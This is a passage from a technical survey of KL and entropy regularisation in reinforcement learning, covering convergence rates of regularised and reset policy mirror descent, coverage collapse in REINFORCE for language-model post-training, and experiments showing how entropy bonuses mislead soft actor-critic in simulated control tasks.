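$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta r(a)}.$$

This update leaves π_β unchanged. Taking logarithms and subtracting the same equation for π_β shows that each step multiplies the difference log π_k − log π_β by 1 − ηβ, apart from an additive constant that normalisation removes. After k steps, about e^{−βηk} of the original difference remains.

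Tasks with many decisions are easier to handle in continuous time, with t in place of ηk. Let G(t) be the learner's shortfall under the regularised objective, and let E(t) be the expected discounted sum of KL(π_β‖π_t) along runs of π_β. The gradient flow raises log π_t(a|s) at a rate equal to the regularised advantage of a. Adding up these advantages along the runs of π_β gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-\beta E(t)-G(t).$$

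So E(t) is at most e^{−βt}E(0), and because G never rises along the flow, G(t) is at most βE(0)/(e^{βt} − 1).

The older way of choosing β is to add this optimisation error to the linear bound on the loss of π_β, which gives a total of at most a constant times β plus a constant times e^{−βηk}. Setting β = log k/(ηk) makes the exponential equal to 1/k, and the total error is then of order log k/(ηk).

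Müller and Cayci improve on this by replacing the linear term with their bias bound, which shrinks like e^{−Δ/β}. Their proof bounds the difference in return between two policies by the square root of a KL divergence, so the optimisation term shrinks like e^{−βηk/2}. Apart from polynomial factors, the two terms are equal when Δ/β = βηk/2, which gives β = √(2Δ/(ηk)) and an error of about exp(−√(Δηk/2)). If the optimisation term shrank like e^{−βηk}, the same calculation would give β = √(Δ/(ηk)) and an error of about exp(−√(Δηk)). Both choices of β depend on the action gap Δ, which a learner rarely knows. Choosing β = 1/√(ηk) avoids this and leaves an exponent of −min(Δ, ½)√(ηk).

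However, Müller and Cayci also prove that natural policy gradient without regularisation has a loss of about exp(−Δηk), with upper and lower bounds that match up to polynomial factors. This is far smaller than exp(−√(Δηk)) when Δηk is large, so regularisation does not give a faster final rate when values are exact.

A single decision shows exactly how much it costs. If the learner starts at the reference, the update above keeps it on the path of regularised optima. After k steps, it is at the regularised optimum for a penalty of

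$$\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\eta\beta)^k}.$$

This is at least 1/(ηk), the penalty the unregularised learner reaches after the same k steps. The table gives the resulting return loss for two arms with a gap of 0.1, a uniform reference and η = 1.

| Steps k | β = log k/k | β = √(Δ/k) | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0046 | 0.0000045 |
| 300 | 0.00053 | 0.00043 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.0000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

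Regularisation never helps in this setting, however few steps the learner takes. Its well-known benefits must therefore come from something the setting leaves out, such as sampled rewards, continuous actions or ordinary gradients. At k = 1,000, the choice from the cruder analysis beats the one from the sharper analysis, because each minimises an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself.

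### Lowering β during training

If the learner starts at the reference, the linear bound and the bound on G(t) combine into

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{\beta\,D(\pi^*)}{1-e^{-\beta t}}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest as β → 0, when it approaches D(π\*)/t. With continuous actions, though, D(π\*) is usually infinite, so the bound gives no information at any β.

Sethi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the regularised optimum as an intermediate target and lowering β while the learner runs. They assume that noise acts on the controlled system in every direction and that the learner follows exact gradients of the regularised value. They split the learner's error into the optimisation error at the current β, the bias of the current regularised optimum, and the learner's current penalty, which can only reduce the total. If β falls smoothly, the regularised value improves throughout.

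With finitely many actions, the schedule β = 1/(1 + s), where s is the running time, gives a loss of order 1/s. For general action spaces, under further conditions, the slower schedule β = 1/√(1 + s) gives a loss of order 1/√s, up to a logarithmic factor. If the running time is known in advance, a constant β chosen for it gives a loss of order 1/s for finitely many actions, and the same up to a logarithmic factor for general action spaces. So for general action spaces, not knowing when training will stop worsens the rate from roughly 1/s to roughly 1/√s.

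The earlier example of a quadratic reward peak suggests that this drawback is partly an artefact of the proof. For a single decision with a d-dimensional action and a nearly flat reference, the schedule 1/√(1 + s) gives a loss of about d/(2√s), the faster schedule 1/(1 + s) gives about d/s, and no penalty gives d/(2s). In discounted tasks like those above, comparing the learner with a slightly spread-out policy instead of π\* also avoids the infinite constant. For a smooth peak, this gives a loss of order (log t)/t without any regularisation.

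*Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (Dong, 2026) extends the approach to problems such as running a power plant, where an operator switches between a few modes and pays for each switch. In the regularised problem, the operator switches at random times, choosing a switching rate for each pair of modes and incurring a KL penalty for departing from a rate of 1. Dong assumes smooth, bounded costs and dynamics, noise in every direction, a positive discount rate, and switching costs that make a direct switch cheaper than a detour through a third mode.

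The bias in the optimal value is of order β log(1/β), even though the number of modes is finite. The logarithm arises because an operator who wants to switch at once needs a very high rate x, which incurs a penalty of about β log x by the time the switch happens. The average delay of 1/x also reduces the value, and x = 1/β roughly balances the two losses. With the schedule β = 1/√(1 + s), Dong proves that the error falls like log s/√s. For a constant β, his bound is of order 1/(e^{βs} − 1) + β log(1/β). Setting β = log s/s gives (log s)²/s, so here too, knowing the running time in advance allows a better bound.

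A learner can also lower β exponentially if it increases its step size at the same time. One such method is Li, Lan and Zhao's homotopic policy mirror descent. Müller and Cayci report that its error shrinks like γ^k and that, for several schedules, its policies converge to the maximum-entropy optimal policy.

That name can refer to two different policies, and the values in the exponent determine which one a schedule leads to. If the update uses soft values, the learner tracks π_β and ends at the optimal policy nearest the reference over the whole run. If it uses the plain Q-values of the current policy, the exponents of two optimal actions in a state differ only by the remaining error in their values, divided by β. When the values converge faster than β falls, this difference vanishes, and the learner chooses among the optimal actions in each state in the same proportions as the reference.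 With a uniform reference, it chooses uniformly among them, as the temperature decoupling gambit does.

### Schedules and sampled rewards

With exact values, a learner can lower β arbitrarily fast because it corrects the probability of every action at every step. A learner that has to try an action to learn its reward cannot make all of these corrections, so the same guarantee does not apply.

A learner chooses between two arms with noisy rewards, picking each with probability proportional to e^{r̂/β}, where r̂ is its current estimate of that arm's reward. If noise has left the better arm's estimate 0.5 below the other's after 100 rounds, then under the schedule β = 1/√k the learner picks the better arm in round k with probability at most e^{−0.5√k}, which is 0.7% at round 100 and falling. These probabilities add up to at most 0.32 over all later rounds, so the learner has at least a 68%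 chance of never trying the better arm again, unless its estimate of the other arm changes. With exact rewards, the learner converges to the optimum under the same schedule.

A schedule of the form β = c/log k avoids this if c is large enough. The learner picks an arm that seems worse by g with odds of k^{−g/c}, and these odds sum to infinity over all rounds whenever g is at most c. To recover from any misjudgement, c must be at least as large as the biggest gap that bad luck could produce. But a large c makes the learner slow to abandon arms that really are worse. With c = 1 and a true gap of 0.1, the odds on the worse arm are k^{−0.1}, which takes 10²⁰ rounds to fall to 1%. With c = 0.1 they would fall to 1% after 100 rounds, but the unlucky learner above would have only a few chances in a billion of trying the better arm again.

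A learner that uses one β for all arms cannot distinguish a bad arm from one it has hardly tried. It can instead give each arm its own amount of randomness and reduce that amount as it tries the arm more often. The K-learning algorithm of the previous section solves the same problem by raising the value of uncertain actions.

### Moving the reference

Instead of weakening the penalty, a learner can keep β fixed and repeatedly replace the reference with its latest policy. Suppose it solves each round exactly with penalty strength 1/η. For a single decision, every round multiplies the policy by e^{ηr} and renormalises, so after k rounds

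$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{k\eta r(a)}.$$

This is the regularised optimum for the original reference and a penalty strength of 1/(kη). In general, the values of 1/β add across rounds. One round at β = 0.1 and another at β = 0.05 are equivalent to a single round at β = 1/(10 + 20) ≈ 0.033.

In the three-action example with a reference that picks A 1% of the time, one round at β = 0.1 raises A's probability to 5%. Two rounds raise it to 13%, five to 75% and ten to 99.8%, which matches the figure for β = 0.01 in the earlier table. With a yes/no reward, each round adds η to the log-odds of success. At η = 1, a reference that succeeds once in a million tries needs 19 rounds to reach 99% success, and one that succeeds once in a hundred tries needs 10.

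The equivalence also holds for discounted tasks with many decisions and random transitions if each round counts the KL penalty over the whole run. The earlier equation for the path of regularised optima depends only on the current policy, not on the reference. So a learner that makes π_t its new reference and solves the next problem exactly continues along the same path.

When each regularised problem is solved exactly, resetting the reference gradually removes the regularisation, and with it the bias of a fixed β. This is an advantage if the goal is the return of π\*. Korbak and colleagues instead take the posterior at a particular β as the goal, and repeated resets move the policy away from that posterior.

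A learner that resets the reference at every step is using mirror descent, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. With a KL penalty and the current policy's Q-values, each step gives π_{k+1} ∝ π_k e^{ηQ^{π_k}}, which is the update of unregularised natural policy gradient. The β = 0 column in the table of return losses therefore also applies to a learner with a KL penalty of strength 1 toward its latest policy.

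*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses resets for one-shot tasks, in which a language model answers a prompt with a single response. It measures coverage by C, the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce an optimal response to a prompt. With exact updates, the loss after k rounds is at most log C/(ηk), which is the earlier coverage bound with β = 1/(ηk).

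Moving the reference also averages out errors in the estimated rewards. If round j uses an estimate r̂_j, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀ exp(η Σ r̂_j), so it depends only on the average of the k estimates. Suppose two actions have rewards that differ by 0.1, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single pair of estimates puts the actions in the wrong order 44% of the time, but the averages over 100 rounds do so only 8% of the time. A learner could get the same accuracy by collecting 100 estimates before updating once, but a moving reference stores the running average in the policy, so the learner can improve while it collects them. Averaging does not remove errors that point the same way in every round, and it requires fresh estimates of every action, including those the policy has nearly stopped taking.

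Combining a fixed penalty β with the moving reference makes the learner gradually forget old estimates. An estimate that is n rounds old has a weight of (1 − ηβ)ⁿ, so the policy averages over roughly the last 1/(ηβ) rounds. Averaging over fewer rounds cancels less noise, but forgetting is useful in tasks with many decisions because old Q-values describe policies the learner no longer uses.

### How ordinary gradient ascent can lose the best response

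Exact resets and a weak fixed penalty lead to the same policy, so any reason to prefer resets must come from how well a learner can solve each problem. Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient (REINFORCE) can perform extremely badly with a weak fixed penalty.

The task has one prompt and a target loss ε of at most 1/64. The best response has a reward of 1, and the starting model gives it a probability of 1/6. A second response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and starts at 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses with zero reward. Coverage is good, since it takes only six samples on average to see the best response. The policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for every response, so learning about one response does not interfere with learning about another. The gradients are exact.

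Ordinary policy gradient changes a response's logit in proportion to its advantage times its current probability, while natural policy gradient uses the advantage alone. At the start the average reward is about ½, so both good responses have an advantage of about ½. With ordinary policy gradient and a learning rate α, the first step raises the best response's logit by about α/12 and the second response's by about α/6. The second response gains more because it is twice as likely, and its higher probability then makes it grow faster still.

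Expected reward rises throughout this phase because both good responses become more likely relative to the worthless ones. But the best response loses probability to the second. Once the worthless responses have almost no probability, the second response has almost all of it, and the remaining loss is about 3ε. At each step, the logit of the best response then rises by only about 3εα times that response's tiny probability, so recovery is very slow. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

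A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse if the final loss is to be at most ε. In this task, π_β gives the second response 2e^{−3ε/β} times the probability of the best one. A loss of at most ε requires this ratio to be at most ½, so β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. Such a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after the best response has become exponentially rare. A stronger penalty could prevent this, but the loss of π_β itself would then exceed ε. β must be of order ε here because the task's gap is 3ε. For a fixed gap Δ and small ε, β can be as large as about Δ/log(1/ε).

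The theorem covers every fixed learning rate α up to 1/5 and every fixed β, including zero. Suppose the loss is at most ε from step T onwards. Then at some earlier step the probability of the best response was between

$$\tfrac13\,e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}\quad\text{and}\quad 7\,e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)},\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\;\ge\;\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

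With no penalty, the lower bound on T rises to (2/(315α)) e^{1/(16ε)}. The table evaluates both bounds at α = 0.2. Its last column gives the number of exact mirror-descent updates with η = 1 needed to reduce the loss to ε.

| Target loss ε | Fewest gradient steps, any fixed β | Fewest gradient steps, β = 0 | Exact mirror-descent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 | 47 |
| 0.001 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 463 |
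| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁷⁰ | 4,621 |

The theorem is almost uninformative for a target loss of 1% and is strong only for very small targets. The gap between the two responses also shrinks with the target, so a learner stuck in this task loses only about 3ε. The result is a worst case for reaching a very precise optimum, and it does not show that REINFORCE typically ends up with a large loss.

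Mei and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues cite, had shown that softmax policy gradient can stay near a bad policy for a time inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. The newer theorem shows that good initial coverage does not prevent such delays. Yet on this task, drawing 20 responses from the starting model and keeping the best one would miss the best response only 2.6% of the time.

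### Resets with approximate updates

Strong regularisation toward a recent policy makes the problem easier for gradient ascent. Each round's target is close to its starting policy, so the best response cannot become rare before the learner reaches it. Huang and colleagues turn this into a general method called approximate policy mirror descent. In each round, the learner sets the reference to its latest policy, then trains on the regularised objective until it is close to that round's exact optimum.

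Errors could build up over the rounds, so their main theorem specifies how small they must be. Over T rounds, each new policy has to be within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

of the exact optimum for its round. The final loss is then at most log(2C)/(ηT), almost the same as with exact updates. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives the optimal responses at least half the probability that the starting model gave them.

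These conditions are hard to meet. With C = 6 and η = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% takes 249 rounds, each of which must come within about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its target. "Most prompts" means a share of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)), which is about 80% for T = 249.

Huang and colleagues show that gradient ascent can meet the conditions when the policy is a softmax over fixed features and the reward is linear in the same features. One of their algorithms is a simplified version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, that adds resets and omits the clipping of large probability ratios. The number of gradient steps it needs grows as C/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the scale of the rewards and features. The number of samples also grows with the number of features. Their task with the near-best response satisfies these assumptions, so resets reduce the number of steps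 from exponential to polynomial.

They also ran both methods with exact gradients on a milder version of the task, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, an initial probability of 1/16 for the best response, and a learning rate of 1. With a fixed reference and β = 0.042, REINFORCE first reached a return of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With β = 1.28, reaching the same return took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10. Resetting was therefore up to 14 times faster, which is useful but far from an exponential speedup.

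Resetting the reference after every gradient step would not be better, because the penalty would then have no effect at any β. Right after a reset the policy equals its reference, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, so the learner follows plain REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues' theory calls for solving each round quite accurately, but they remark that practitioners commonly take one to four steps per round.

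They extend the guarantee to algorithms that fit log(π/π_ref) to the rewards by least squares, such as those behind the Kimi language models. If such an algorithm draws fresh samples but keeps the original model in the ratio, they expect the same coverage collapse, because its optimum is the same π_β. This does not follow from their theorem, because the lower bound concerns the path of gradient ascent on expected reward, and a least-squares loss with the same optimum can produce a different path.

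The positive results do not cover networks that learn their own features, and they treat a response as a single action instead of a sequence of tokens. The negative result covers only plain gradient ascent on a table of logits. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist in larger models with noisy gradients, but they do not prove it.

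## Entropy bonuses in constructed tasks and simulated robots

Experiments on entropy bonuses in robotics mostly use soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates the soft value of each action under the current policy. The actor turns each state into the mean and spread of a Gaussian (a bell curve), from which the agent draws its action, and a squashing function keeps the action within limits. Exponentiating the critic's values would give the ideal policy for a state, but that policy can have any shape, so SAC looks for the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence to it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) prove in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that, with exact values and finitely many actions, this procedure converges to the policy of the permitted shape with the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus.

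### A precise good state and a forgiving bad one

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a two-step task in which the best policy under the entropy-regularised objective does badly. Every action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and every other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and β = 1.

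With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp in the soft value becomes an integral over the action range. The two soft values are

$$V_\beta(\text{good})=\log\big(0.2\,e^{1}+1.8\,e^{-20}\big)=-0.609,\qquad V_\beta(\text{bad})=\log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big)=-0.307.$$

After discounting they are −0.603 and −0.304, so the bad state looks better by 0.30. Because the two halves of the first action range are equally wide, the odds of taking the good branch are e^{−0.30}, or 0.74 to 1, and the regularised optimum takes it 42.6% of the time. Once there it almost never misses the narrow interval, but its overall return is −0.15, compared with 0.99 for the task optimum.

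The good state is worth 2 more in reward, but using it well requires staying within a tenth of the action range, which lowers the entropy by log 10, or 2.30. The lost entropy outweighs the extra reward at β = 1, but not at any β below 2/log 10, about 0.87.

| β | Soft value, good state | Soft value, bad state | Chance of the good branch | Return loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.609 | −0.307 | 42.6% | 1.14 |
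| 0.5 | 0.195 | −0.653 | 84.3% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.678 | −0.861 | 99.95% | 0.001 |

### Why SAC ends up on the wrong side

At β = 1 the exact optimal policy chooses between the right and wrong halves of the action range with nearly even odds, but SAC did worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean of SAC's policy in the first state settled near the middle of the wrong half.

The bell shape contributes to this in both steps. In the good state, the exact optimum spreads evenly over the narrow interval. A bell curve has tails, and any tail outside the interval incurs a penalty of 21, so the curve has to be much narrower than the interval. The best bell curve has a soft value of about −1.02 instead of −0.61. In the bad state, a wide, squashed bell curve is almost uniform and loses almost nothing. Restricting the policy to a bell curve therefore more than doubles the bad state's lead.

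For the policies SAC learned, Zhang and colleagues report discounted soft values of −1.70 for the good branch and −0.49 for the bad one. The means and spreads they list imply about −1.19 and −0.31, which leaves the order unchanged. In the first state, the ideal policy for such values has one constant density on the left, the good side, and a higher one on the right, the bad side. A bell curve fits this shape best when centred on the right. With the reported values, the best fit still puts about 30% of its probability on the good side. But researchers often evaluate SAC by executing the mean action, as Haarnoja and colleagues did, and here the mean action always leads to the bad state.

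Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without an entropy bonus, and it learned to take the good branch. It maximises the plain return, under which the good state is worth 1 and the bad state −1. PPO still had to learn the precise action soon enough that early losses did not teach it to avoid the branch. An agent that acts uniformly at random in the good state earns −17.9 there on average, and the good branch pays off only if the agent hits the narrow interval more than 90% of the time.

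### Losses without a limit

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy task into a way of sabotaging other tasks. They insert a new state between a chosen state and each state that can follow it. In the inserted state, one interval of actions leads on to the original next state and another leads to an added exit that ends the run. If the intervals have widths w₁ and w₂, and taking them is worth Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the inserted state is

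$$\beta\log\big(w_1e^{Q_1/\beta}+w_2e^{Q_2/\beta}\big).$$

Adjusting the widths and the exit reward can set this to any number. A wide, worthless exit can make a poor next state attractive to an agent with an entropy bonus, while an agent that maximises return ignores the exit. A small reward for passing through cancels the extra step's discount, so the task optimum is unchanged. According to the theorem, the regularised optimum at the chosen state can then follow any distribution over actions. As a corollary, modifying every state this way gives a task whose regularised optimum earns as little as the worst policy in the original task, while the best achievable return stays the same.

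The published claims are somewhat too broad. Two actions that lead to the same next state also lead to the same inserted state, so the construction cannot reverse a preference that comes only from their immediate rewards. The policy will also sometimes take the added exits, so its return need not equal the worst original return exactly. But the toy task alone shows that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the good state is worth L more than the bad one but requires an action within a fraction p of the range, and any other action there is disastrous. The regularised optimum favours the bad branch whenever β log(1/p) exceeds L, which happens for any L if p is small enough.

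This agrees with the general bound, which limits the loss to β times the difference in accumulated entropy between π_β and π\*. In the toy task at β = 1, that difference is 1.99 and the loss is 1.14. With finitely many actions, the entropy per step lies between zero and log|A|, so the bound is finite. With continuous actions, entropy has no such limits, because the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the interval's width, which falls indefinitely as the interval narrows and grows indefinitely as it widens.

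The required precision grows quickly, though. For the bad branch to overcome a lead of 100 at β = 1, a single interval would have to cover less than 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the range. A lost bonus of that size arises more naturally in long tasks with many controls. Without discounting, 44 separate choices are enough if each has to fall within a tenth of its range. A quadrotor that has to hold each of four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range loses 9.2β of bonus at every step, or about 920β over a run with γ = 0.99.

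In the theorem, the task is also chosen after β. If any one of these tasks is held fixed, the loss still vanishes as β falls to zero, because good actions fill intervals of positive width.

### Vehicle, quadrotor and quadruped

To see whether real control problems have this structure, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO in six simulated environments with five random seeds each. They expected three of them to require precise actions:

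- In Vehicle, the agent steers and accelerates a car that has to follow a quarter-circle at high speed. The simulation includes slip, and the car starts in a position where it has to correct its course at once.
- In Quadrotor, the agent sets the speeds of four rotors separately to follow a simple path after a small disturbance.
- In Opencat, the agent controls the eight joints of a small walking robot.

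SAC used a fixed β of 0.2 and PPO had no entropy bonus. PPO's learning curves ended above SAC's in all three environments. In a simplified Quadrotor, where the agent controlled only the total thrust and the pitch, SAC learned quickly. When the agent controlled all four rotors, SAC failed every time, while PPO succeeded.

To find out what went wrong, they trained a second critic on the same data as SAC's critic, but without the entropy bonus. In one Vehicle state, where the car was about to leave the track, SAC's soft values were high over a broad region of actions, and its chosen action took the car further off course. The second critic gave high values only to a small region of actions that brake and steer the car back, and PPO's action lay in that region. SAC's data therefore already contained the information needed to act correctly.

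They then built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that compares the two critics' values for several sampled actions in each state. If the values differ too much, the actor uses the plain values for its update. They also tested soft Q-learning, which also uses an entropy bonus, with and without this change. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations; higher returns are better.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
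|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, β = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic β | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The changes in Vehicle and Quadrotor go in the direction the theory predicts for both algorithms. The evidence for SAC is modest. If each average comes from five runs, SAC's improvement is only about 1.5 times its standard error in Vehicle and about twice its standard error in Quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not propose AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing two value landscapes in every state becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

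SAC did better than PPO in the other three environments. Two were Hopper, a one-legged robot that is a standard benchmark, and Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing up and balance. The third, Obstacle2D, puts a wall between the agent and its goal. Moving straight ahead earns a reward for progress, hitting the wall brings a penalty of 200, and reaching the goal earns 500. PPO's policy stayed in front of the wall and its spread shrank, so it stopped trying the moves that lead around. SAC got past the wall and averaged 502. PPO failed to reach the optimum in Obstacle2D even though it had the right objective.

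### The bonus in the update and the bonus as a reward

AdaEnt still gives the actor a bonus for randomness in the current state and removes only the bonuses expected in later states. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, had already separated these two uses of entropy, calling the current-state bonus the entropy cost and the later-state bonuses the entropy reward. Their variant SACLite keeps the cost and drops the reward everywhere, while SACZero keeps the reward but subtracts its running average.

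The distinction makes a large difference in the toy task. If the policy in each state is proportional to e^{Q/β}, where Q is the plain return of that same policy, the good branch's Q is 1.98 higher than the other branch's after discounting. At β = 1 the agent then takes the good branch 88% of the time instead of 43%, and the loss falls from 1.14 to 0.24.

Yu and colleagues focus on how an entropy bonus gives the agent an incentive to prolong a run, which they call reward inflation. With continuous actions, the entropy can be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the run early.

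The simplest example is a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left, receives a reward of −0.05 per step, and ends the run by reaching the right end. An action between 0.8 and 1 moves it right, and any other action between −1 and 1 moves it left. A uniformly random policy has an entropy of log 2, which adds 0.14 per step at β = 0.2, so the agent gains about 0.09 per step by never finishing. With γ = 0.99, the task return is −5 for staying forever and about −0.2 for going straight to the right end, so the regularised optimum falls about 4.8 short of the task optimum.

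A KL penalty toward the uniform policy would not cause this. Each deliberate move right would then be penalised by at most 0.2 × log 10, or 0.46, so leaving would lower the objective by about 2 in total, whereas wandering at random would still lower it by about 5. The entropy bonus also depends on the units of the action. Relabelling the action range as −10 to 10 adds log 10 to the entropy at every step, although the task is the same.

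In the experiment, SAC with β fixed at 0.2 hardly ever reached the end, while SACLite and SACZero learned to do so. SAC with automatically adjusted β also succeeded but took longer. In a version of the task that never ends, all three did equally well.

A more natural case is BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, SAC's robot had learned to do the splits. It could not fall from that position, so it collected entropy bonuses until the time limit. By 1.2 million steps the bonuses had shrunk because β had dropped, yet at 2 million steps the robot was still sometimes doing the splits. The SACLite and SACZero robots soon stopped doing the splits.

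Yu and colleagues tested 26 continuous-control tasks. On the four standard locomotion benchmarks, SAC and SACLite had very close results, with neither ahead overall. SACLite did much better than SAC on two robot-arm tasks, pushing a box and picking one up, and on three of eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite. The two were about equal on the other five. The arm and control-suite tasks do not end early, so reward inflation cannot explain the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the bonus keeps shifting the values the critic has to learn as β changes, and it changes which states look worth reaching. Subtracting the average bonus removed most of the problem in box-pushing, which points to the shifting values, but it did not help in the control-suite tasks, which points to the change in which states look worth reaching.

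These results are mostly evidence against the entropy reward. SACLite still has an entropy bonus in every policy update, and in some tasks it performed better with a larger initial β.

### Entropy as an aid to optimisation

There is good evidence that randomness helps a learner reach a good policy. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used a 5 × 5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. Even though they computed the policy gradient exactly, which eliminated sampling noise, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. None did when they added an entropy bonus that decayed during training.

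Ahmed and colleagues explain this by the shape of the objective. The return is almost flat in every direction near the policy that goes to the smaller reward, and a valley of poor policies separates that policy from the better one. Adding entropy to the objective creates directions of improvement at the inferior policy, and in the slice they examined, a smooth path through a more random policy connects the two. Regularisation did not help natural policy gradient with exact values in the earlier comparison, but Ahmed and colleagues used ordinary gradients, which can stall when a useful action has become rare.

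They also trained simulated robots with Gaussian policies whose spread they fixed by hand. In Hopper and Walker, policies with spreads above 0.1 reached final returns 2 to 8 times as high as those with a spread of 0.1, and the best learning rate for a spread of 1 was ten times larger than for 0.1. In HalfCheetah, all spreads ended at about the same return. Because the effect varies between tasks, either side's examples may not generalise.

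Ahmed and colleagues measured those returns with the spread set to zero, so the agent always took its mean action during evaluation. As in the linear-quadratic case, this removes the loss from random actions if the mean action is optimal. It does not help in the toy task, where the mean action is wrong.

### SAC's automatic temperature

Choosing β by hand is difficult because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, and the rewards change as the agent improves. In Haarnoja and colleagues' version of SAC, the user sets a target entropy instead. The algorithm maximises return while keeping the policy's average entropy at or above the target, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes how β rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random.

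β often falls a long way during training, much as it would under annealing, but it stops falling once the entropy reaches the target. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the entropy constraint to bind, since a deterministic policy is optimal for the task itself. If every task-optimal policy has less entropy than the target, β settles at a positive value and the policy falls short of the task optimum however long training continues.

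The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, an entropy of −1 means a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a range from −1 to 1. If the reward near the best action falls off quadratically with curvature κ, the agent loses about 0.004κ per step. The loss grows with curvature because the target fixes the spread, whereas with a fixed β the loss was β/2 whatever the curvature. Under a fixed entropy target, doubling all rewards doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged.

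The entropy target can also affect which states the agent visits. The derivation by Haarnoja and colleagues requires the policy's entropy to meet the target at every time step, averaged over the states the agent might be in at that step. In the toy task, a precise policy in the good state has an entropy of at most log 0.2, or −1.61, which is below a target of −1. Acting at random in the bad state has an entropy of 0.69. The agent meets the target at the second step with the least loss, 0.52, by visiting the bad state 26% of the time solely to raise the average. The constraint is looser in the implemented algorithm, which uses one β for all steps and averages over stored experience. A task-optimal policy can have an entropy of −0.80 when averaged over both steps, so a target of −1 need not cause any loss under that averaging.

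*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the entropy target during training, which moves the constrained optimum toward the task optimum, much as the annealing schedules with proofs do. Some practitioners deliberately do not go all the way to the task optimum. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a study of a simulated underwater robot, uses a target of −1.8 and does not let β fall below 0.018. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, this floor lowers the return by about 0.18 per action dimension if the rewards are quadratic and the agent samples its actions.

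### An entropy budget for the whole run

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead propose constraining the total discounted entropy of a run. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future entropy. Neither estimate includes β, so changing β no longer shifts the values the critics have to learn, which was one of the problems Yu and colleagues had suspected. The algorithm adjusts β until the entropy expected from the current state onwards matches a target. The agent can therefore act more randomly where randomness is harmless and less randomly where it needs precision.

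In the toy task, an entropy target of −1 per step gives a total entropy budget of −1.99 after discounting. A task-optimal policy can have a total entropy of −1.59 and can always lower it by acting less randomly, so it can meet the budget without visiting the bad state, which removes the loss of 0.52 under the per-step constraint. However, Zhan and colleagues overstate the contrast with SAC when they describe it as enforcing one entropy level in all states. Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy so that it can differ between states.

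DSAC-E adds the budget to DSAC-T, a variant of SAC whose critic estimates the whole distribution of returns. Each algorithm was trained on eight standard benchmarks for 1.5 million steps, with five seeds. DSAC-E matched or beat every alternative on all eight. The table shows results for four of the benchmarks and includes TD3, which resembles SAC but has no entropy bonus.

| Algorithm | Humanoid | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
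|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC-E | 12,542 | 8,640 | 3,901 | 7,780 |
| DSAC-T | 10,829 | 7,086 | 3,660 | 6,424 |
| SAC | 9,336 | 6,427 | 2,483 | 6,201 |
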